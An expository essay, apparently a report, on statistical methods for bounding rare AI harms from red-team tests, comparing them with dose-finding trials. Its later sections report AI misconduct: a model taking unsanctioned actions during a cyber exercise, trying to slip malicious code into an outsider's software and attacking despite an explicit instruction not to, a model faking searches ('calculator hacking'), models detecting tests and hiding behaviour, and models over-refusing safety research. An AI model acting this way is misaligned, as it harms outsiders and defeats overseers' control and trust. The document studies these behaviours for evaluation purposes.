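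Sekulovski, Bartoš and colleagues (2026) compared 28 methods in a preregistered study, *Comparing Variable Selection and Model Averaging Methods for Logistic Regression*. They simulated 100 sets of outcomes from each of 11 real data sets, and 463 of the 1,100 were separated. On those, Firth's method ranked eighth for the accuracy of its coefficients and predictions, and the LASSO, which penalises the total size of the coefficients, ranked second. Ordinary maximum likelihood had coefficient errors trillions of times as large as the reference method's, but its prediction errors on held-out records were only about a third larger. A separated fit can therefore predict tolerably well for cases like those in its data, but that would not help anyone judge level C.

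Firth's method also had a failure rate of 29.7% under separation, which seems to contradict the proof that its estimates are finite. A failure meant that the program stopped with an error and returned nothing usable, so a finite but absurd estimate did not count. Almost all the failures came from two of the seven data sets with separation (28.6%), on which every run failed. One had 6,033 predictors for 102 records, so many predictors were redundant and the proof does not apply. The other had 34 predictors for 345 records, and the program's search for the maximum may have been at fault.

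These results need some care, because Sekulovski and colleagues had not expected separation and decided to report it separately only after the simulations had begun. The ranking of Firth's method also leaves out the data sets on which it failed. Such failures are unlikely in dose-finding, because the curve has one predictor and, with two tested levels, anyone can calculate the penalised fit by hand. The LASSO's good result is harder to carry over to dose-finding, because the LASSO normally leaves the intercept unpenalised and so would estimate a harm rate of zero at every level after a series with no observed harm.

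Firth's correction has spread beyond yes-or-no outcomes. In 2001, Heinze and Schemper applied it to models of the time until an event. Potts, Deutscher and Bergherr (2026), in *Adressing Separation*, extended it to joint models, which combine the time until an event with repeated measurements. Such a model would suit a red team that scores an agent's conduct after each action and records how long the agent works before causing harm. In the paper's example, none of the 74 people in one group had an event, and the uncorrected coefficient was −19.8 with a standard error of 4,343.

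Researchers have already used Firth's correction on language models. In *Please Reach Out* (Benson, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered 840 prompts covering 42 symptoms of depression or anxiety at four levels of severity, the lowest being no symptom, and the study recorded whether they referred the user to professional help. If a model made no referrals at the lowest level, the results could be separated, so Benson and colleagues used Firth's method to compare each level with the one below. All eight models made significantly more referrals for mild symptoms than for none, but further increases in severity did not always have a significant effect.

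This study is structured like a dose-finding test, with ordered levels and a yes-or-no outcome, and it uses the penalty under favourable conditions. Every level had 210 prompts, so unequal sample sizes could not create a slope, and Benson and colleagues did not extrapolate to an untested level. They also reported the observed referral rates separately, which was sensible because their statistical models had 45 parameters each. With that many parameters, the penalty adds about 22 imaginary referrals to the 840 answers, by the approximation of Puhr and colleagues. Four of the eight language models rarely referred anyone to a helpline, so the imaginary referrals could make up a large part of any rate fitted for those four.

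## What does a red-team test with no harm, or almost none, show about the harm rate?

Any estimate of the harm rate at an untested level depends on a penalty, a prior or a skeleton. The rate at a tested level is easier to estimate because it can be done without fitting a curve across levels. If the attempts are independent and each has the same chance of causing harm, a test with no harm limits how large that chance can plausibly be.

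### The exact bound and the rule of three

If the harm rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent attempts all pass without harm is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance is exactly 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

If the harm rate *p* were above the 95% upper bound, a test of *n* samples would show no harm less than 5% of the time. At the bound, (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and log(1 − *p*) is about −*p* when *p* is small, so the bound is roughly 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

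| Attempts | Maximum-likelihood estimate, no harm | Rule of three | Exact bound, no harm | Exact bound, one harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0% | 15% | 13.9% | 21.6% |
| 100 | 0% | 3% | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 520 | 0% | 0.58% | 0.57% | 0.91% |
| 2,100 | 0% | 0.14% | 0.14% | 0.23% |

The maximum-likelihood estimate is zero in every row, but the bound falls as the evidence grows. A single harm event raises the bound by a little over half.

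In the red-team example, level A had no harm in 20 attempts, so the 95% upper bound on its harm rate is 13.9%. Level B had three harms in 20, which gives a bound of 34%. With a target of 20%, only A passes.

Giving the probability that the harm rate is below some value requires a prior, so the 13.9% bound does not mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below 13.9%. With a uniform prior, which treats all rates from 0% to 100% as equally likely before the test, the rate at A has a 95% chance of being below 13.3%.

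Many published evaluations use a different interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which relies on the central limit theorem. The standard error is √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*), where *p̂* is the observed share, so when a test finds no harm, the interval contains only zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 sets of test results with between 3 and 100 questions each. With 100 questions, these nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time.

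That shortfall looks small because the simulated rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, but it is much larger for rare harms. If the true rate is 0.1%, 100 attempts will produce no harm 90% of the time, and the interval then excludes the true rate. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, an approximation that works well in small samples. They consider the exact interval too wide, but in a safety test an overly wide interval errs on the side of caution.

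### How much a clean result should change the odds

A bound describes one model. To decide whether a clean result makes a dangerous model less likely, one has to compare how often dangerous and acceptable models would produce it. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, does this for a riskier model with harm rate *p* and a safer one with half that rate. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is

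[(1 − *p*)/(1 − *p*/2)]ⁿ.

Multiplying the prior odds that the model is the riskier one by this ratio gives the new odds. AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean run on all of them has a ratio of 0.073, which lowers the chance that the model is the riskier one from 50% to 7%. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77 and the chance falls only from 50% to 44%.

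Kaur also calculates the chance of "false certification", in which a model with a given harm rate passes with no harm events. Keeping that chance below 5% takes 299 harm-free trials if the harm rate is 1%, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is 4.95%, and 2,995 if the rate is 0.1%. The calculation uses the equation for the upper bound, solved for *n* instead of *p*.

| Riskier model's harm rate | Clean trials for false certification below 5% | Clean trials to cut the odds tenfold | Clean trials to cut the odds a hundredfold |
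|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

The 5% is the chance that a model with a 1% harm rate passes the test, not the share of approved models that are risky. Suppose half of all models have a harm rate of 1% and half have 0.5%. The riskier models pass 299 trials 5% of the time and the safer ones pass 22% of the time, so 18% of the models that pass are the riskier kind.

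The last column fits a regulator who starts from even odds and thinks releasing an unsafe model is a hundred times as bad as delaying a safe one. This regulator should approve the model only if the odds that it is the riskier kind have fallen to one in a hundred.

The arithmetic is correct, but the inputs are less certain. Kaur, who works at APIsec Research Labs, the research arm of a security company, assumes the harm rates because published estimates are sparse. Kaur also assumes that nobody could run more than 100,000 trials, which would make the last row infeasible. That limit suits human red teams better than automated tests. OpenAI researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations in one study of model misbehaviour.

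Kaur's most surprising result is about a test with exactly one harm event. The table shows how much each result on 520 prompts multiplies the odds of the riskier model.

| Riskier model's harm rate | No harm | One harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 0.5% | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 0.1% | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 0.01% | 0.97 | 1.95 |

One harm moves the odds further than a clean result does in the bottom two rows, but less far in the top two. The two results move the odds equally far when the riskier model's harm rate is about 0.133%, and this crossing point falls in proportion to 1/*n* as the test grows.

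Kaur correctly describes a clean result above the crossing point as stronger evidence than an observed failure, but this suggests that the two results favour different models. When the riskier model's harm rate is above about 0.27%, a single harm in 520 prompts also favours the safer model. At a rate of 1%, the riskier model would cause 5.2 harms on average and the safer one 2.6, so a test with only one harm is more likely with the safer model.

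All of this depends on defining "safer" as half the harm rate. If the safer model could never cause the harm, one genuine harm event would be enough to establish that the tested model is not the safer one. Kaur treats whether a model can cause the harm at all as a separate question about capability. If testers can reproduce a harmful output, the model is able to produce it, but no number of clean attempts can show that a model is unable to.

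### What counts as one trial

The bound assumes independent trials. Suppose five experts each spend a day on a model, make 20 attempts each and find nothing. Counting 100 trials gives an upper bound of 3.0%. But each expert chose every attempt based on the previous ones, so Kaur would count five campaigns, which gives an upper bound of 45% on the share of campaigns that succeed. Kaur considers treating the steps of a campaign as separate trials the most likely way to misuse the calculation in the evaluator's favour.

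Fixed lists of prompts have a milder form of the same problem. Their writers often produce many variants of one template, and a model that refuses one variant will probably refuse the others. If the variants come in groups of *m* and the correlation within a group is ρ, the usual correction divides the number of prompts by the design effect:

effective sample size = *n*/[1 + (*m* − 1)ρ].

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured such correlations in tests of ability and found about 0.74 among variants of the same maths template, but only 0.037 among coding tasks from the same software repository. The table applies both values to a clean run on 520 prompts, built from 52 templates with ten variants each. The last column comes from a beta-binomial model, which lets the harm rate vary between templates.

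| Correlation within templates | Effective sample size | Bound from effective size | Bound from beta-binomial model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 520 | 0.57% | 0.57% |
| 0.037 | 390 | 0.76% | 0.67% |
| 0.1 | 274 | 1.1% | 0.82% |
| 0.74 | 68 | 4.3% | 3.1% |
| 1 | 52 | 5.6% | 5.6% |

The same 520 clean results can therefore support bounds that differ by a factor of ten. The effective sample size is a shortcut, and Kaur advises against putting it into the exact formula. In this case, the shortcut gives a conservative bound.

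A clean test cannot show which row applies, because identical results contain no information about how results vary together. The correlation has to come from other data, and Qiu estimates it from a pilot test or from earlier models' results on the same benchmark. In the maths test, when 100 problems came from ten templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. Widening the intervals using the correlation from a pilot restored nearly full coverage.

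The correction worked less well for scores that count a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds, with coverage of only 76% even with ten templates. Red teams often report this kind of score, giving the share of scenarios in which at least one of many attacks succeeded. Qiu did not study harm, and correlations among rare harms could be quite different from those among maths answers.

Even a careful disclosure can leave it unclear whether a harm rate counts prompts or responses. Kaur cites the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts. The exact 95% interval for the share of prompts that draw a harmful response is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many responses were harmful. The share of harmful responses would be closer to what users experience, because they receive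 individual responses.

### Whether the test would have found the fault

A red team that never finds anything will report a clean result for every model. To know what its silence is worth, one needs two rates: how often its procedure succeeds against a model that has the fault, *q*₁, and how often it succeeds against an acceptable one, *q*₀. Kaur shows that a clean campaign multiplies the odds of a fault by

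(1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀).

A high attack success rate alone does not make a red team's clean result convincing, because it also matters how often the attacks succeed against acceptable models. Suppose, for illustration, that a campaign succeeds against 90% of faulty models and 10% of acceptable ones. A single clean campaign then cuts the odds of a fault by a factor of nine. If the rates are 90% and 85%, a clean campaign cuts the odds by a factor of only 1.5, and even five clean campaigns cut them less than one of the first kind. If the two rates are equal, however high they are, a clean campaign does not change the odds.

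A team can measure *q*₁ with a positive control, a model known to have the fault. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests catch them. The control also needs enough trials, since a team that succeeds in all ten campaigns against it has a 95% lower bound of only 74% for *q*₁. If *q*₁ is 74% and campaigns never succeed against acceptable models, a clean campaign reduces the odds of a fault to about a quarter of their earlier level, whereas a perfect detector would reduce them to zero.

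A control also has to resemble the model under test. If the new model hides its behaviour when it recognises a test, the success rate against the control will overstate the success rate against the new model.

The upper bound also applies only to prompts like those in the test. Kaur compared the wording of AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. By one measure, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to each other and 0.057 to the real queries. This difference isn't a flaw in a test of deliberate attacks, but a clean result on AdvBench sets no upper bound on the harm rate in ordinary use without a further argument linking the two.

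### When attack success rates can be compared

Developers often report that a new model has a lower attack success rate than an old one. Showing such a difference takes more data than bounding a single rate. Kaur calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% requires 3,679 prompts for each model, over twelve times the 299 needed to bound one model's rate at 1%.

More data does not help if the two rates measure different things. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, which depends on the kinds of attack, the conditions and the definition of success. A meaningful comparison has two requirements. The underlying probabilities must be worth comparing (conceptual coherence), and the reported rates must measure them accurately (measurement validity). Comparing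 three-year survival under one cancer treatment with two-year survival under another would fail the first requirement, however many patients the trials had.

The number of attempts per prompt often causes trouble because the success rate of an attack can depend on it. Suppose one system always responds harmfully to 2% of prompts and never to the rest, while another responds harmfully to every prompt 2% of the time. With one attempt per prompt, both have a success rate of 2%. With 50 attempts per prompt, counting any harmful response as a success, the first still has a rate of 2% but the second has 64%.

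Real systems seem to fall between these extremes. VentureBeat reports figures from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 for attacks on an agent that operates a graphical interface. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt at least one attack had succeeded in 78.6% of scenarios. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have reached 78.6% by about the eighth. So some scenarios fail within a few attempts, while in about a fifth all 200 attempts fail, and 200 attempts on one scenario give much less information about the harm rate than one attempt on each of 200 scenarios.

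The second condition often fails because of the judge, the person or program that decides whether an attack succeeded. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the judge's verdict from the true success criterion, which nobody can apply directly. When harm is rare, even small errors by the judge can greatly change the result. If the judge misses 30% of harmful responses, the upper bound on the harm rate after 520 prompts with no recorded harm rises from 0.57% to 0.82%. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, it will record about five harm events in 520 prompts for a model that caused none.

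### A clean result in a 2026 system card

Anthropic published the system card for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. In its tests of AI agents, resistance to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page, improved the most. According to The Decoder, no attack on the browser agent succeeded in 129 test scenarios.

If an agent passes all 129 scenarios and the scenarios are independent, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/129), or 2.3%, about one scenario in 44. An agent that would fail in 1% of such scenarios has a 27% chance of passing all 129. Lowering the bound to 1% would take 299 scenarios without a failure.

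The result also applies to the model together with its safeguards. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports a success rate of 3.70% for the same browser test without the safeguards. At that rate, the chance of 129 clean scenarios in a row would be 0.8%, so the safeguards very likely helped, provided the two figures count the same thing. They may not, because no whole number of scenarios out of 129 gives 3.70% (four gives 3.10% and five gives 3.88%). The percentage may count individual attempts instead.

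The upper bound on the harm rate could be much higher per environment than per attempt. In an earlier browser test, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment and based each result on roughly 2,200 to 3,200 attempts, which suggests 22 to 32 environments. If 3,000 attempts in 30 environments had all failed, the bound would be 0.1% per attempt but 9.5% per environment.

TechFeed also reports Anthropic's caution that a fixed benchmark may overstate resistance, because real attackers keep changing their methods. The 2.3% therefore applies only to attacks like those in the test. Still, anyone can calculate it from the published count, but not from "0%" alone.

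### Forecasting harms that no test has shown

A yes-or-no test records a refusal the same way whether the model had a 5% chance of complying with the request or a one-in-a-billion chance. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used the probabilities that such a test leaves out to forecast failures in deployments much larger than the test.

The researchers first measured each query's elicitation probability *p*, the chance that it would produce a specified harmful output. They converted this to a score, −log(−log *p*), and took the ten queries with the highest scores. According to extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score often falls along a straight line near the top. Extending the line fitted to those ten queries gives the score that one query in 100,000 would exceed, even if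 the test had only 1,000.

Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If these figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by over three orders of magnitude on average.

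Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out every other way of giving the same instructions. In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled full responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a telling keyword. They correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst query would succeed in more than half of attempts. Throughout, they assumed that test and deployment queries came from the same source and that attackers did not adapt to the model.

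*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) identifies two ways the forecast can fail. The top of the distribution may not follow a straight line, or the test may lack a rare kind of query that appears in deployment. The second problem is similar to the one with the untested level C.

They tested the method on real user prompts labelled toxic in a public dataset, measuring the chance that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen because its error was large, it was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude. They propose training the model so that its rare failures follow the line. This cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings, but by a factor of only about 3 on the toxic prompts, where they changed the model as little as possible.

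Another attempt at extrapolation also came out too low. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) predicts severe errors from mild ones in 21 language models, using the law that relates the number of small earthquakes to the number of large ones. The predicted ranking of the models correlated weakly with the actual ranking (0.44), but the predicted counts of severe errors were too low for 17 models and too high for none. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) reports that the shape of the distribution's extreme end did not distinguish four models on a toxicity test once the average and the size of the extremes were known.

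Testers can also make harm more common during the test and then correct for the change. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes altering a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, then weighting each answer by how probable it was under the original model compared with the altered one. If the altered model gives an answer 100 times as often as the original, each occurrence counts as one hundredth.

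In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare behaviour in stages. They keep the prompts with the most extreme responses, generate similar ones, and repeat. If each of three stages keeps the top tenth, the last group represents one prompt in a thousand. The method needs as few as 200 evaluations, but the prompts are artificial strings of words drawn from a mathematical distribution. Eshra and colleagues therefore present the probabilities as a common measure for comparing models, not as estimates of how often a behaviour will occur in use. They studied overlong and repetitive responses.

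The most direct approach is to test on real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took users' conversations with an earlier OpenAI model and had the new model write the next response. Across 60 comparisons, covering 20 kinds of misbehaviour in three releases, the predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release.

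Sample size still limits what a simulation can find. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations would miss it 90% of the time, and the upper bound on the failure rate would then be 30 times the true rate.

Their largest error for GPT-5.4, which had a different cause, concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the rate after release was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the gap to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. A confidence bound would not have covered this error, because it accounts only for chance. For example, two cases in 100,000 conversations give an upper bound of 6.3 per 100,000,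 less than a fifth of the rate after release.

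## Do the stages of AI deployment behave like doses?

An upper bound covers only the level that produced the results. In the CRM, a clean result at one level also lowers the estimates for all the others. This works only if the levels are in the right order. O'Quigley and Conaway assume that each level has a higher true probability of toxicity than the one below it, and they require the fitted curve to rise in the same order. This assumption is usually safe when the levels are amounts of one drug. AI developers also move up in steps, but a step often changes several things at once.

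### The ladders now in use

The best-known ladders are the capability thresholds in developers' frontier safety policies. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before deployment, and a model that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence, and the company's leadership decides. Google DeepMind's framework uses "critical capability levels" in a similar way. Anthropic's policy once included unilateral commitments to pause, which were the closest equivalent in these documents to a trial's stopping rule. The company dropped them in February 2026.

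On these ladders, capability and safeguards rise together. The safeguards are meant to keep the remaining risk tolerable, so if a policy works as intended, a deployed model above a threshold does no more harm than one below it. The CRM would therefore fit a rising curve to a risk that developers intend to keep flat.

Anthropic's releases in 2026 show the same difficulty. In April the company restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, citing a leap in its hacking ability. In June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The second release had wider access but stronger safeguards, so it is not obvious which carried more risk.

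A pilot in Utah has simpler stages. In October 2026 the company Nolla Health began this state-authorised pilot, in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments to adults. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. In the first, a physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients before the patient receives it. In the second, the system issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them afterwards each day. In the third, physicians review a weekly sample. The system can choose only from preapproved topical treatments and does not handle severe acne.

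The company and two state bodies share control of the pilot. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the company must follow a safety protocol for twelve months, and all parties must sign any change to it. The state relaxes certain rules for the company but does not endorse its technology. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it must work with the agency that regulates the industry to grant such an agreement. Doctors do not always agree with the outcome. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) answers a letter, signed by 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board, about an earlier AI prescribing pilot.

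In 2025, Jacqueline You, Tina Hernandez-Boussard and colleagues proposed in *npj Digital Medicine* that hospitals introduce AI tools in four phases modeled on clinical trials: safety, efficacy, effectiveness compared with existing practice, and monitoring after deployment. Each phase is meant to answer a different question about the tool. The CRM is a method for choosing how much of a treatment to give. That choice belongs within the first phase, but the framework does not supply a scale of doses for it.

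| Ladder | What changes at each step | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier safety policies | Capability and safeguards | The developer's leadership |
| Mythos Preview to Fable 5 | Model, access and safeguards | Anthropic |
| Utah acne pilot | Physician review | The company and two state bodies, by agreement |
| Four-phase hospital framework | The question under study | The health system |

### What a clean record in Utah would show

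The exact bound from the previous section applies directly to the Utah numbers, if each patient counts as one independent trial.

| Patients without harm | 95% upper bound on the harm rate | Chance of this record if the true rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 37% |
| 500 | 0.60% | 0.7% |

Accounts differ on where the second stage ends. ASCO AI in Oncology reports that the stage itself covers 500 patients, whereas *Becker's Hospital Review* reports that it ends at the 500th patient overall. In that case, only 400 patients would have received prescriptions without prior approval, and the bound for that stage would be 0.75%. Either bound is useful for common problems, such as a cream that irritates the skin. But if a reaction affects one patient in 10,000, there is a 95% chance that none of 500 patients would have it.

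The first 100 patients need to be analyzed separately because a physician can stop a bad prescription before it reaches them. If none of them is harmed, that is evidence about the physician and the AI system together, and the next stage removes the physician's veto. A better measure for the first stage is how often the physician rejects the system's choice, since that shows what the system would have done alone.

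Rejections should also be more common than injuries. The company reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases, so the disagreement rate could be almost 4%. At 4%, the chance of 100 consecutive approvals is 1.7%, and a reviewer would expect about 20 disagreements in 500 patients. Some disagreements are harmless, since two good dermatologists may choose different creams, so a panel could define beforehand which ones count. A dose-finding method would then have events to work with long before a patient was injured.

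### Does harm rise with the level?

If the stages are ordered by capability, the evidence against a rising curve is already fairly strong. It comes from an incident at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026 the institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with open internet access and the usual cyber safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, the model tried to slip malicious code into an outsider's software project. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that this attempt caused no real-world harm.

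*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios to find out how common such behaviour is. Each scenario gave the model a permitted target and a record of failed attempts to reach it. The researchers counted the runs in which the model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. They also analysed the models' written reasoning to see why the other runs stopped before that point.

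| Model | Runs with an attempted attack | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
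| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

The CRM fits a curve that cannot fall, which would suit OpenAI's three models well because the rate rises with each release. For Anthropic's models, the rate fell from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1, so the curve would fit poorly. With equal numbers of runs, the best such curve would give both models a rate of about 30%, which is half the measured rate for Mythos 5 and a hundred times the measured rate for Mythos 5.1.

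Järviniemi and colleagues are cautious about what caused the fall, because the newer Claude models also suspected more often that somebody was testing their alignment (whether they act as their developers intend). A real fall would still not be surprising, because a more capable model may recognise harmful requests better and its developer may have trained it to refuse more. Models can also refuse too much. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found that two Claude models often refused to help with safety research. A yes-or-no record of harm would count those refusals as successes.

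The two models at 0% stopped for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because of practical obstacles, while Opus 5.5 mostly stopped because an attack would be harmful or outside its task. If a developer gave both models wider access, some of GPT-5.5's obstacles might disappear. The harm rate at one level does not show why a model stopped, so a tester would need to read the transcripts as well as count the harms.

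The best reply is that a developer can hold capability constant by keeping the same model, with its weights and safeguards unchanged, and varying only what it is allowed to do. The four levels of the invented coding agent, from reading code to working on live systems, follow this pattern. Each level allows everything the one below it does and more, so more can go wrong. Utah's pilot also follows this pattern, provided the company doesn't change the system during the year.

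Even so, more permission may not always mean more harm. An agent that cannot use the proper tool may look for a way round the restriction. In all of the UK AISI scenarios, the models had already tried the permitted route and failed, and some then turned to outsiders. The researchers did not compare blocked models with unblocked ones, so we can only conjecture that being blocked caused this, but the possibility is a reason to check whether the levels are in the right order. Human approval could also add errors if a tired reviewer overrides a correct decision.

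A developer can check the order more directly than a doctor can. One dose changes the patient who receives the next, but a developer can reset an agent and give it the same task at every level. Only tasks that end in harm at one level and not at the other help to show which is riskier. If the two levels were equally risky, the chance that five such tasks would all have the harm at the higher level would be 1 in 32, so that result would be decent evidence that the order is right. But if the wider permission adds one harm per thousand tasks, finding five would take about 5,000 tasks, and random variation between runs would make the comparison less clear.

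The levels also have to limit what the agent can actually do. Doctors control how much of a drug they give, but an agent may exceed the permissions its developer assigned. In the July test, internet access was on, so the boundary of the exercise depended on the model staying within it. Järviniemi and colleagues later replayed the incident in simulation. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include evidence that the target was a real person with no part in the exercise. With 16 such additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run they observed. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs, giving an upper bound of 28% on the attack rate.

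A permission level therefore has to be enforced by technical barriers, such as a closed network or missing credentials. If the developer only tells the agent to stay at level 2, some harms recorded at level 2 may come from level 4 actions.

### Several scales at once

Holding the model and the safeguards fixed makes the ladder simpler, but a developer may still want to vary other conditions. The coding agent could work on a test copy of the system or on live systems, with or without human approval, which makes four settings. The test copy with approval should be the safest, and live systems without approval the most dangerous. It is unclear whether working on live systems with approval is riskier than working on a test copy without approval.

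Cancer researchers have the same problem when they combine two drugs. They can usually assume that more of either drug raises the risk, but they may not know whether more of drug A and less of drug B is riskier than the reverse. *Design specification of Partial Ordering Continual Reassessment Method based on consistency conditions* (2024) illustrates this with a grid of three doses of each drug. The combinations have a partial order, which means that researchers know which is riskier in some pairs but not in others.

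Wages and colleagues developed the partial-order CRM for such trials. The statistician first lists several complete orders of the combinations that agree with what is known, and gives each order a prior weight. After each result, the method fits a one-parameter curve to each order. As *A Simulation Study Evaluating Phase I Clinical Trial Designs for Combinational Agents* (2021) describes, it then picks the order with the highest posterior probability and assigns the combination whose estimated harm rate under that order is closest to the target.

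The probability of an order comes from how well it predicts the results. If π*ₘ* is the prior weight of order *m*, and *Lₘ* is the average likelihood of the results under that order, taken over the prior on the curve's parameter, then

posterior probability of order *m* = π*ₘLₘ* / Σ*ₖ* π*ₖLₖ*.

An example with the coding agent shows why the order matters. Each of the first three settings has had 20 attempts, and the target rate is 20%. Both orders use the same skeleton (0.05, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.35) and differ only in which of the two middle settings comes first.

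| Setting | Harms in 20 attempts | Estimate if live systems are the riskier step | Estimate if working alone is the riskier step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test copy, with approval | 0 | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| Test copy, alone | 1 | 6.1% | 16.1% |
| Live systems, with approval | 4 | 14.2% | 7.3% |
| Live systems, alone | not tested | 28% | 30% |

If live systems are the riskier step, the method assigns the next attempt to live systems with approval, where the estimate is closest to 20%. If working alone is the riskier step, it assigns the agent to work alone on the test copy. The results are about 15 times as probable under the first ordering as under the second when each is fitted as well as possible, so the first gets roughly 94% of the probability if both start with equal weight. This calculation takes a shortcut by using each ordering's highest likelihood instead of its average. With three harms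 on live systems and two on the test copy, the ratio would drop to about 2.5.

If all 60 attempts had been clean, the two orders would fit the results equally well. The two middle settings had the same number of attempts, so each curve would have the same likelihood under either order. Only harms can therefore provide evidence about the order in the partial-order CRM. In an AI test with no harm events, the order would still depend on the developer's prior, and so would the choice of the next setting.

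The number of possible orders is another obstacle. *Bayesian Model Averaging for Partial Ordering Continual Reassessment Methods* (2024) gives the example of three doses of one drug combined with two of another, which have five possible orders. A three-by-three grid has 42. Four scales with only two settings each, say capability, access, autonomy and safeguards, have 16 combinations and 1,680,384 possible orders. That is too many to fit, so the developer has to choose a few. If the true order isn't among them, the method can give the wrong answer however long the test runs.

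A start-up rule in the simulation study offers some protection. It divides the combinations into zones, and the trial cannot enter a new zone until it has tried every combination in the zones below. For the coding agent, that means testing both middle settings before the agent works alone on live systems. A developer could adopt this rule without fitting a curve. It adds few tests when there are four settings, but with 16, many of the tests would go to combinations that nobody intends to deploy.

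So it seems best to use few scales. A developer could hold safeguards and access constant, arrange the settings it would actually use in a single order, and reserve the partial-order method for one or two pairs whose order is in doubt.

### Are the attempts comparable?

The CRM assumes that results are independent and that every result at a given level has the same chance of harm. Patients differ, but investigators hope that the next few will resemble the last few, and one patient's reaction does not alter another's. AI tests can break these assumptions in several ways.

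All copies of a model share the same weights, so they also share its faults. A patient with an unusual metabolism affects one result in a drug trial, but a model fault triggered by some event, such as a change in widely used software, could stay hidden through thousands of clean attempts and then harm many users on the same day. More attempts under the old conditions would do little to reveal it. Shared weights do help in one way, because the model being tested is identical each time and the variation comes from tasks and users, which a developer can sample deliberately.

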